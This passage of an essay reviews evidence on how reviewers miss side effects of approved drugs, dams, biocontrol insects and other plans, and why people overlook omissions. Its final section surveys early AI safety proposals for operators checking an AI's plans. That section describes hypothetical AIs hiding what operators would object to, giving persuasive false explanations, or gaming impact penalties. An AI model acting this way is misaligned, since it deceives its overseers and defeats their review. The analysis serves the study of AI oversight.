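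The two environmental audits counted predictions or effects rather than approved plans, which can give a very different figure. In the British audit, the six unpredicted impacts were less than 1 per cent of all impacts predicted or found, but they could have affected as many as 21 per cent of the projects.

If a plan has n major effects and reviewers miss each one independently with probability q, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5 per cent, they will miss something major in 14 per cent of plans with three major effects and in 64 per cent of plans with twenty. Equally good reviewers will therefore miss something major in a larger share of plans in fields where each plan has more major effects.

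By the same formula, a dam with only three ecosystem effects would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one surprise, even at the 35.7 per cent rate for dams built in the 1990s. The true share of dams with a major surprise is probably lower, because surprises are likely to cluster at badly studied dams and some may have been minor. Still, large dams probably do not have a lower miss rate than drugs.

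Of the four, the drug study comes closest to a true miss rate, because it counted approved products and could detect omitted effects.

### Why the figures may be too high or too low

The drug counts include some events that were minor or were not misses, and researchers may prefer to study projects with a bad reputation, such as mines. Both would make reviewers seem to miss major effects more often than they do.

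Poor monitoring and slow harms have the opposite effect, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

Refused plans are a further difficulty, because nobody sees what they would have done. The miss rate can therefore only be the share of approved plans that prove harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans would do serious and unexpected harm, and reviewers refuse 80 of those and approve everything else. Of the 920 plans they approve, 20 are harmful, so their miss rate is 2.2 per cent. In another field only 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and reviewers approve all 1,000 without reading them. Their miss rate is 2 per cent, almost the same as the first group's, although they caught none of the harmful plans and the first group caught four fifths.

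A low miss rate may therefore mean that the reviewers are good or that the plans were mostly harmless. If reviewers reject the plans that are hardest to predict, the miss rate will also understate how often they would miss a major effect across all proposals.

### Insects released to control weeds

Some plants become weeds when people bring them to a new country without the insects that eat them at home. Since the nineteenth century, scientists have released insects, and a few mites, fungi and worms, from a weed's native range to control it. These "agents" breed and spread by themselves, so a mistake can be permanent. Researchers now test each candidate before officials decide whether to allow its release.

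Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed the record of 512 agents. They graded harm to other plants on a five-step scale from minimal to massive and counted it as significant only if a plant's population suffered. Scientists had recorded some harm from 43 agents, but only 4 of the 512 (0.8 per cent) had done significant harm.

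Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) reached a similar result in a later review, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* They found that 60 of 457 agents released by 2008 (13 per cent) had attacked native or useful plants. They judged that only two of these agents, both weevils that eat thistle seeds, might reduce a plant's population. They separately discussed a third insect, a moth that had spread beyond the countries where it was released.

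Reviewers in this field have an easier task than most because they know which harm to look for, that the insect may eat the wrong plant, and have a standard test for it. *Successes We May Not Have Had* describes "no-choice" tests, in which researchers give the insect one plant species at a time to find every species on which it could complete its life cycle. Researchers can't test every plant in a country, so they start with the weed's close relatives, which the insect is most likely to eat besides the weed itself, and work outwards. About three quarters of the attacks that Hinz and colleagues found were on plants in the same family as the weed.

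When researchers did test a plant, the result was usually right. Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases and classed 62 as unpredicted. In 58 of the 62, nobody had tested the plant before the release. That share is high partly because they classed any attack on an untested plant as unpredicted. Only four cases involved an agent attacking a plant that researchers had tested and cleared, and none of the four did significant damage.

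Testing is only part of the reason for the low rate of serious harm. Most plant-eating insects feed on only one or two families of plants, so many of these agents would have been fairly safe without it. Before 1960, researchers either did no testing or mainly checked that an insect would not eat crops. Of the agents first released in that period, 18 per cent attacked other plants, compared with 10 per cent of those first released from 1991 to 2008, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. There was a clearer fall, from 12 to 1 per cent, in the share of agents responsible for the most worrying attacks, in which the insect can live on the other plant indefinitely. Better testing probably explains only part of the improvement, because older agents have had more time to attack other plants and officials have become stricter.

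The worst cases came from the choice of what to test. In the late 1960s, scientists released one of the two weevils, the European *Rhinocyllus conicus*, in North America to control imported thistles. Officials wanted to know that it was safe for crops but did not require tests on native plants. Researchers tested only one native thistle, and only for whether adult weevils would feed on it. The weevil now attacks several native thistles, including a threatened species, Pitcher's thistle. This effect was out of scope under the rules of the time.

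The moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, had become famous for clearing cacti from Australian farmland. In 1957 scientists released it in the Caribbean against native cacti that farmers considered weeds. It later reached Florida, perhaps on nursery plants, where it threatens one of North America's rarest cacti. Hinz and colleagues think people should have anticipated its spread. Suckling and Sforza think the damage from both insects was predictable.

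A test for one kind of harm does not detect other kinds. American scientists released beetles to control saltcedar, an invasive shrub, and the beetles ate it. But the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, nests in saltcedar, so the United States stopped people from moving the beetles between states. Suckling and Sforza found far less information about such indirect effects than about direct attacks, so the 0.8 per cent figure leaves them out.

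There is also little monitoring. Suckling and Sforza concede this but argue that someone would usually notice a plant population in decline. That is plausible for a cactus in Florida but less so for an obscure herb in a remote valley. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that a review of more than 425 papers found most of the studies badly designed for measuring effects on the weed's population growth. Scientists who do not properly measure the intended effect are unlikely to have measured all the unwanted ones.

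New Zealand provides better evidence because researchers there looked in the field for damage from 25 agents. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* calls the results reassuring. The researchers did find the broom seed beetle on a plant it was not supposed to attack, and the beetle's clearance is one of the four mistaken clearances in the global review.

Even if the true rate of serious harm is several times higher than 0.8 per cent, it is still low compared with the figures for drugs and dams. Reviewers can evidently do well when they have one main danger to consider and a direct test for it.

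### How often do reviewers raise false alarms?

Reviewers could avoid every miss by refusing every plan, so a miss rate should be read alongside the rate of mistaken refusals. Host-specificity tests can cause such refusals because a caged insect will often eat plants it ignores in the field. Suckling and Sforza report that officials might have rejected some very successful biocontrol agents that have done no harm to other plants if they had had the results of later laboratory tests.

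South African researchers faced this problem in the 1990s, when three beetles they wanted to release against invasive nightshades also developed on aubergines in the laboratory. The researchers argued for release partly because nobody had recorded the beetles as aubergine pests in their native range. One of the three now heavily damages its target weed, and Hinz and colleagues knew of only one attack on aubergines, in a private garden plot.

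The best-known study of false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in 2013 in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings". The first volume had described dangers that governments ignored despite warnings. Critics of precautionary regulation, including John Graham and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued that precaution also does harm, because society loses the benefits of whatever is restricted. Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist.

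Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and websites. They counted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and then on journal articles.

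Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. In some of the others, no regulator had acted. For example, health agencies never restricted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over its supposed link to autism and kept recommending it.

The four false alarms were American decisions about saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and one soldier died. A member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making a vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. The committee never properly discussed the idea, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended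 the programme. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable given what scientists knew in 1976.

They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their method can't support this. They started from a list of 88 alleged false alarms and upheld the allegation in 4 cases (5 per cent). The rate of false alarms is the share of all precautionary decisions that proved unnecessary, and they had no sample of such decisions.

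Hansen and Tickner's standard of proof also makes a false alarm very hard to establish, because every unsettled case counts against the critics and scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. They themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of human cancer.

A regulator can also overreact to a danger that is real but small. Hansen and Tickner rejected the claim that acid rain was a false alarm, pointing out that it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests. They were right that the risk was real, but this does not settle whether the response was proportionate. Graham complained that blocking new nuclear plants had made the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answered partly by citing radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity, without working out whether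 blocking the plants had left the country better off.

The study shows that people who complain about false alarms often choose poor examples. It does not show how many good plans reviewers refuse, which is harder to find out than how many bad ones they approve. When regulators wrongly approve a drug, the patients it harms are evidence of the mistake, but when they wrongly refuse a safe drug, there is usually no evidence.

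### Are surprises mostly bad?

Missed effects would matter less if most of them were beneficial. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), Albert Hirschman argued that ignorance of projects' difficulties is often useful, because planners who knew about the difficulties would never start them.

Hirschman's main example was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 per cent of the bamboo it relied on flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other parts of the country, used timber and looked into faster-growing species. This cost more than the original plan, but the mill survived with a more varied supply and employed thousands of people. Hirschman thought that planners typically underestimate both the trouble ahead and their own ability to deal with it. He called whatever hides the trouble from them the "Hiding Hand".

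Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, replied that the Hiding Hand has an "evil twin". Planners may underestimate a project's difficulties and also overestimate their ability to overcome them, and then the project goes badly.

In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If Hirschman was right, costs should usually exceed the forecast, but benefits should exceed it by more. In all eight types of project, the opposite happened on average. Railways, on average, cost 40 per cent more than forecast and carried 34 per cent fewer passengers. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $150 million. If benefits are proportional to passengers, those average errors would turn the expected gain of $50 million into a loss of $41 million.

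Flyvbjerg also criticised Hirschman's evidence, which came from 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Hirschman privately admitted wanting to emphasise unexpected successes, and his field notes show that many of the managers he interviewed thought their projects had failed.

Hirschman's defenders objected to testing his idea statistically at all. Sunstein, despite having written with Flyvbjerg, told him that the Hiding Hand was a story about a mechanism, not a testable hypothesis. Lepenies (2018) also thought it was a mistake to judge qualitative work by a large statistical test. But Hirschman had written that people "typically" behave this way, so it is fair to ask whether they do.

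A stronger objection is that Flyvbjerg measured benefits by use in the first year, although a railway or dam may last for decades. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, complained that this ignores a project's later life and its unintended effects. Ika looked instead for projects that were badly managed but succeeded in the end, and found that the Hiding Hand prevailed in a sample of 161 World Bank projects. A dam that costs 30 per cent more than planned and delivers exactly the expected benefits could support Ika's view, but it would fail Flyvbjerg's test.

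In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a reply to critics, Flyvbjerg accepted that in about a fifth of projects, benefits outrun costs as Hirschman described. *Abolish, Accept, Apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) discusses a later proposal that allows for both the planning fallacy and the hiding hand.

The balance may also depend on who reviewed the project. In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins compared economic returns before and after construction for 43 dams. They found Hirschman's pattern in 33 per cent of the dams and its evil twin in 21 per cent, with gains of $11.3 billion from the first and losses of $2.3 billion from the second. At Chukha in Bhutan, unexpected geology helped push the real cost 159 per cent over the estimate, but the dam's benefits exceeded its costs.

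*Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) found that forecasts for transport projects financed by three development banks were fairly accurate and showed little bias. National governments seem to do worse. In one French review it cites, 10 of 13 projects were less profitable than expected and five lost money for society. Parra López credits the banks' rules, under which a country proposes a project, the bank appraises it, and someone must check the results afterwards. If that is right, much of the usual optimism comes from proponents who exaggerate, and an independent reviewer can correct it. But the banks check their own results, and the mix of projects may explain some of the gap, since roads are easier to forecast than railways and the French projects included high-speed lines.

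Almost all of this evidence is about costs and returns, which planners had at least tried to forecast, so it is a poor guide to side effects on other people. The managers at Karnaphuli had to find more pulp or close the mill, which gave them a strong incentive to be inventive. Manitoba Hydro, by contrast, could go on generating electricity whether or not anyone solved the problem of mercury in the fish.

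## Why do reviewers overlook what a plan leaves out?

Reviewers usually start from someone else's list of likely effects. Experiments have found that both experts and beginners tend to underestimate how much is missing from an incomplete list. How institutions organise reviews can make the problem worse. Some remedies help people think of more objections, but there is much less evidence that they help people think of the important ones.

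### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". One group of students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three of the main branches. The researchers told both groups that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

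Anyone who saw a pruned tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages.

| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
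| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *Consistent answer for "all other problems"* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

Students shown a full fault tree of reasons a car might not start blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39 per cent of failures. When the tree omitted those branches, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by about 6. The students gave the rest to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving dangers off a list can therefore make a plan look safer.

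The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The mechanics gave "all other problems" 6.0 per cent on the full tree and 21.5 per cent when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing. To account for the missing branches, the second figure should have been 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems" and the students moved only 16 per cent. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference may be due to chance. Even the mechanics failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

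The experiment doesn't show whether participants could have named the missing causes, because nobody asked them to. Most drivers have heard of ignition trouble, but a reviewer of a new kind of reservoir may have no similar knowledge of what could go wrong.

### Support theory and its rivals

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation, that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. They used "support" to mean the amount of evidence a description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). The theory's main assumption is that a category usually gets less support when it is described as a whole than its parts get in total when they are listed separately.

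Suppose "battery" has a support of 30 and "all other problems" has 10. The judged probability of another problem is then 10/40, or 25 per cent. If someone instead lists the ignition (15), the starter (15) and anything else (8), their total support is 38 and the judged probability rises to 38/68, or 56 per cent, even though nothing about the car has changed.

Doctors make the same kind of error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of them judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last of these 50 per cent on average. The other half had a list that also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent, although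 together these options cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Every doctor knows that appendicitis causes pain there, so some must have either not thought of it or not given it enough weight.

The wording also changed what people recommended. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32 per cent did.

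Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They think people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14 per cent with seven categories and 25 per cent with four. On this view, "all other problems" gets a low probability because it is only one category, however much it contains. Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, but that even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

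Ding and Feldman found a related effect when they repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans, as Espinosa (2025) describes in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*. The way a question divided up the possibilities still influenced the answers in most scenarios, but usually less than in the original studies.

Two other explanations are possible. Students might be unsure whether a corroded cable is a battery problem or an ignition problem, and so count more causes under the remaining branches. They might also trust that whoever drew the tree left out only trivial causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested both ideas in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that ambiguous categories added to the error but trust did not. The main problem was that causes missing from the tree came to mind less easily. Trust may matter more in real reviews, where an experienced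 consultant has signed the document.

Splitting "other effects" into specific possibilities, as these explanations suggest a reviewer should, can backfire. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, while naming unusual ones lowered it. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease", perhaps because they thought of those examples instead of cancer and heart disease.

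The variety of the examples matters too. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with questions such as how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. People gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse (Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki) than when they were similar (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague). A review that lists six kinds of air pollution and "other effects" may therefore do little to make anyone think of groundwater.

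### Documents, deadlines, specialisms and feedback

Reviewers in institutions also often know only what the proponent has written down. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX airliner, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing later let the software move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and some of the US Federal Aviation Administration officials reviewing the aircraft did not know. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing had submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. By then two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing had considered what would happen if the software activated by mistake, but it misjudged the danger because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Its documents made this misjudgment hard for the officials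 to notice.

The best evidence on time pressure comes from patent review. American patent examiners must search for earlier inventions that would make an application invalid, including ones the applicant left out. The patent office gives examiners fewer hours for each application when it promotes them. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found in 2017 that newly promoted examiners searched less, raised fewer time-consuming objections and granted more patents.

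The evidence on drugs is weaker. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems, but FDA staff disputed the data. Environmental reviewers in the United States also have less time since a 2023 law, which generally gives agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and limits most statements to 150 pages. It is too early to know whether the statements omit more effects as a result.

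Dividing a review among specialists can hide effects that involve more than one speciality. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. When this happened, the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it. An expert on doors and an expert on controls could each have approved their own part. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a fire in 1975 disabled all five emergency cooling systems for a reactor because their electrical cables ran close together. The government programmes for cleaner petrol and for leaking tanks could together have limited the damage from MTBE, but there was a similar gap between them.

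Reviewers also rarely learn how the plans they approved turned out, so they have little chance to correct their judgement. American weather forecasters see every day whether it rained, and research in the 1970s found that when they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 70 per cent of the time. Engineers do not get this kind of practice with embankments. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers' errors had been independent and their ranges the right width, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. They probably shared some assumptions, though, which makes the result less surprising.

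Nobody has measured how much each of these conditions adds to the rate at which reviewers miss omissions. The patent study is the most convincing because the same examiners changed their behaviour when their hours changed. The aircraft and reactor cases show how a review can fail, but investigators picked them because something had gone wrong.

### Should they have seen it coming?

After an accident, a danger often looks obvious. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know who had won gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Fischhoff told others that the British had won, and they said the same facts had made a victory 57 per cent likely. Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias, and it persisted in a further experiment in which people tried to answer as if they did not know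 the outcome.

Hindsight also affects judgements about negligence. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case it caused a flood. Only 24 per cent thought the expense was justified. Another group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them called the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference. About a third of the second group therefore condemned a decision they would probably have made themselves.

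People who investigate failures can easily do the same. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that critics of past intelligence analysis tend to exaggerate how well they would have done and understate how confusing the information was at the time.

The claim that reviewers "should have seen" an effect is more convincing when documents from before the decision support it. For MTBE, written warnings about wells came before the 1990 law. The mercury at Southern Indian Lake is harder to judge because the scientists blamed themselves only after they knew what had happened.

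A better test would be to give the original file to specialists who do not know the outcome and count how many raise the problem. This is difficult with famous cases, because the best-qualified specialists have usually heard what happened.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, the people working on a plan imagine that it has already failed badly and write down reasons for the failure. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a project premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007). He cited 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for outcomes by 30 per cent.

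Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, they did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

Suppose 100 things could plausibly go wrong with a dam, only one of them would be serious, and a reviewer thinks of 10 at random. Thinking of 13 instead raises the chance of including the serious one from 10 to 13 per cent, but it also gives the reviewer three more possibilities to investigate, probably none of them serious.

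The best evidence that premortems find important risks comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to put a new fuse in a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and the others used ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of those missed risks, and an expert panel rated more of their risks as both creative and plausible. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single scenario and only about 20 teams.

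Other results are mixed. In the thesis *Improving Planning*, army cadets who used premortems in field exercises made fewer fouls and took no longer. In another experiment in the thesis, a premortem produced no more reasons than asking people to imagine the worst case, though in a later one it produced more. Collins also describes a study by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem cut students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did, but the premortem group's confidence also recovered the most after they thought of solutions.

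Teams may not act on the problems they foresee. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that were each spending a year making a video game. The teams thought of about 18 reasons for failure on average. One of the main themes was that their games were too complicated, but few teams simplified their designs. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) found that people tend to blame their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather.

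To find side effects, reviewers would need to change the exercise. The diversion at Southern Indian Lake did not fail as a power project, and a team that imagined it had failed might have listed cost overruns and faulty turbines without considering the fish. The team would have done better to imagine that the project generated all the electricity its planners had promised and that people still came to regret it.

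### Checklists, objectors and public comment

Checklists remind people of things that somebody already knows about. In 2009 researchers reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world adopted a short safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, introduced checklists, the rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance. One possible explanation for the smaller drop is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

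A checklist helps less with effects that the people who wrote it did not know about. In 1971 the American geologist Luna Leopold and colleagues published a grid for environmental assessment that paired 100 kinds of action with 88 features of the environment, giving 8,800 combinations. Someone using it to assess Southern Indian Lake would have had to consider water quality and fish, but neither heading would have led them to mercury unless they already knew that flooded soil releases it. A long checklist could even make things worse if reviewers treat it as complete, as people did with the pruned trees.

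Another option is to appoint someone to argue against the plan. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This is a reason to choose reviewers who already have doubts, but they can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

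Even reviewers whose job is to find faults miss most of them. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three, and training improved this only slightly. Because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, they could count how many of them reviewers found instead of counting all their criticisms. The same method could show whether a premortem or a checklist helps reviewers of dams or drugs.

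Public comment brings in people who may know a place or a product in ways the reviewers don't, but it also brings in a lot of unhelpful material. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Researchers have mostly studied whose comments lead an agency to change a rule, and less often whether comments reveal effects the agency had omitted. In a study of 40 federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to make the changes businesses asked for.

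Hearings can reach people who would never write to an agency. In the 1970s the Canadian judge Thomas Berger held hearings in 35 northern communities about a proposed gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley, and almost a thousand residents spoke. Berger recommended delaying the pipeline for ten years and never building one across the northern Yukon. The companies never built the pipeline, so nobody can check which of the residents' fears were justified.

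## What were human operators supposed to check in an AI's plan?

Most of the early writing about checking an AI's plans appeared online between 2007 and 2016. In most versions, the AI would report what it expected its plan to do, and the operators, who give the AI its task and can approve or stop its plan, would decide whether they could accept those effects. They would not have to find side effects themselves or notice what was missing from a list, which people do badly, but they would depend on the AI to leave out nothing important.

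### The burning building

The worry behind these proposals predates them. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a device called the Outcome Pump.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device is mindless but can make a specified outcome far more likely, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user had forbidden explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

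Yudkowsky argued that a request seems safer than it is because people do not consider the plans they would hate most. A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so nobody thinks to forbid it. But anyone who saw the explosion in a written plan would reject it at once. The story is therefore a good argument for looking at the plan before it is carried out, instead of relying on prohibitions written beforehand.

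Yudkowsky concluded, more gloomily, that the only safe wish-granting machine is one that shares all of the user's standards. In the story, the Outcome Pump also has a Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes them before they can press it. An AI that aimed to avoid its operators' objections could likewise do so in ways they would not want, such as hiding whatever they would object to.

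In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay does not argue this and that its main example is not about an AI. The essay is about how much information it would take to specify everything people care about, which affects how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. An AI might correctly predict that the user would hate the explosion and cause it anyway. It would be able to warn its operators but would not necessarily do so.

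### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that an advanced AI should report plans instead of carrying them out. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute's hope of designing an AI with the right goals and letting it act on its own. He put the chance that this would end in disaster above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for the AI's safety. He admitted he had no tight argument for this estimate, but thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

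Karnofsky's alternative resembled Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the user the best one. The user can follow it, ignore it or ask for another. He compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" shows the user the action, its probable intermediate results, and other actions that scored well. A tool might misinterpret a question, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because it would not be trying to bring anything about.

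Yudkowsky replied the same year that a phrase like "user-friendly" hid much of the difficulty. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue tells a player to move a pawn, and the player asks why. The real answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, ending in positions that the program has scored with a formula. Similarly, if an AI said that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold into the right shape.

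These examples concern why a plan works, but an operator worried about side effects mostly needs to know what else the plan will do. Drivers follow Google Maps without understanding how it compares routes. A laboratory could also make the protein and test it, as drug companies do with new medicines, although testing would not help with a plan that people can carry out only once.

Yudkowsky also asked how the program would choose what to tell the user. If its designers score it on whether the final result is good by the program's own measure, a false explanation that persuades the user to act may score best. If they score it on the accuracy of what the user believes, it may choose a harmful prediction that comes true because the user hears it. In both cases the explanation is part of the plan, so the user is no longer judging the plan independently.

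Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, and he did not say any particular failure was certain. He also admitted he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. By 2022 he was more pessimistic and claimed that people could not check any plan powerful enough to be decisive.

### Painting every car pink

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and "sovereign" for an AI that pursues long-term aims by itself. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book, that Bostrom suggested either could have a preview function to describe what it will do before doing it.

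Yudkowsky worked out a more detailed version on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and can ask its operators questions before and during the work. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In the main example, from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), someone tells an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink.

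An AI told to paint all cars pink might paint everything pink to be sure of including anything that could count as a car. It might choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over people standing between the painter and the car. If it used tiny self-copying machines, the machines might keep multiplying after the painting was finished. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask its operators before it developed any new technology or took over new resources. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that the operators should be able to ask further questions to confirm that a plan is acceptable.

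Operators cannot ask about an effect they have not thought of, and the AI will ask for guidance only if it recognises that something is unclear. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that the AI try to avoid all large side effects and report any that remained. He hoped that identifying large effects would be simpler than identifying bad ones, which requires knowing a lot about what people value.

It has not proved simple to define. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's plan and the outcome if the AI did nothing:

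penalty ∝ E[distance(outcome of plan, outcome of doing nothing)]

An AI that cured cancer under this rule would have a reason to keep the number of deaths constant by killing other people. Any action will also eventually change the weather, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow, so every plan might seem to have an enormous impact. Counting only foreseeable effects would solve that problem, but the AI could then release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

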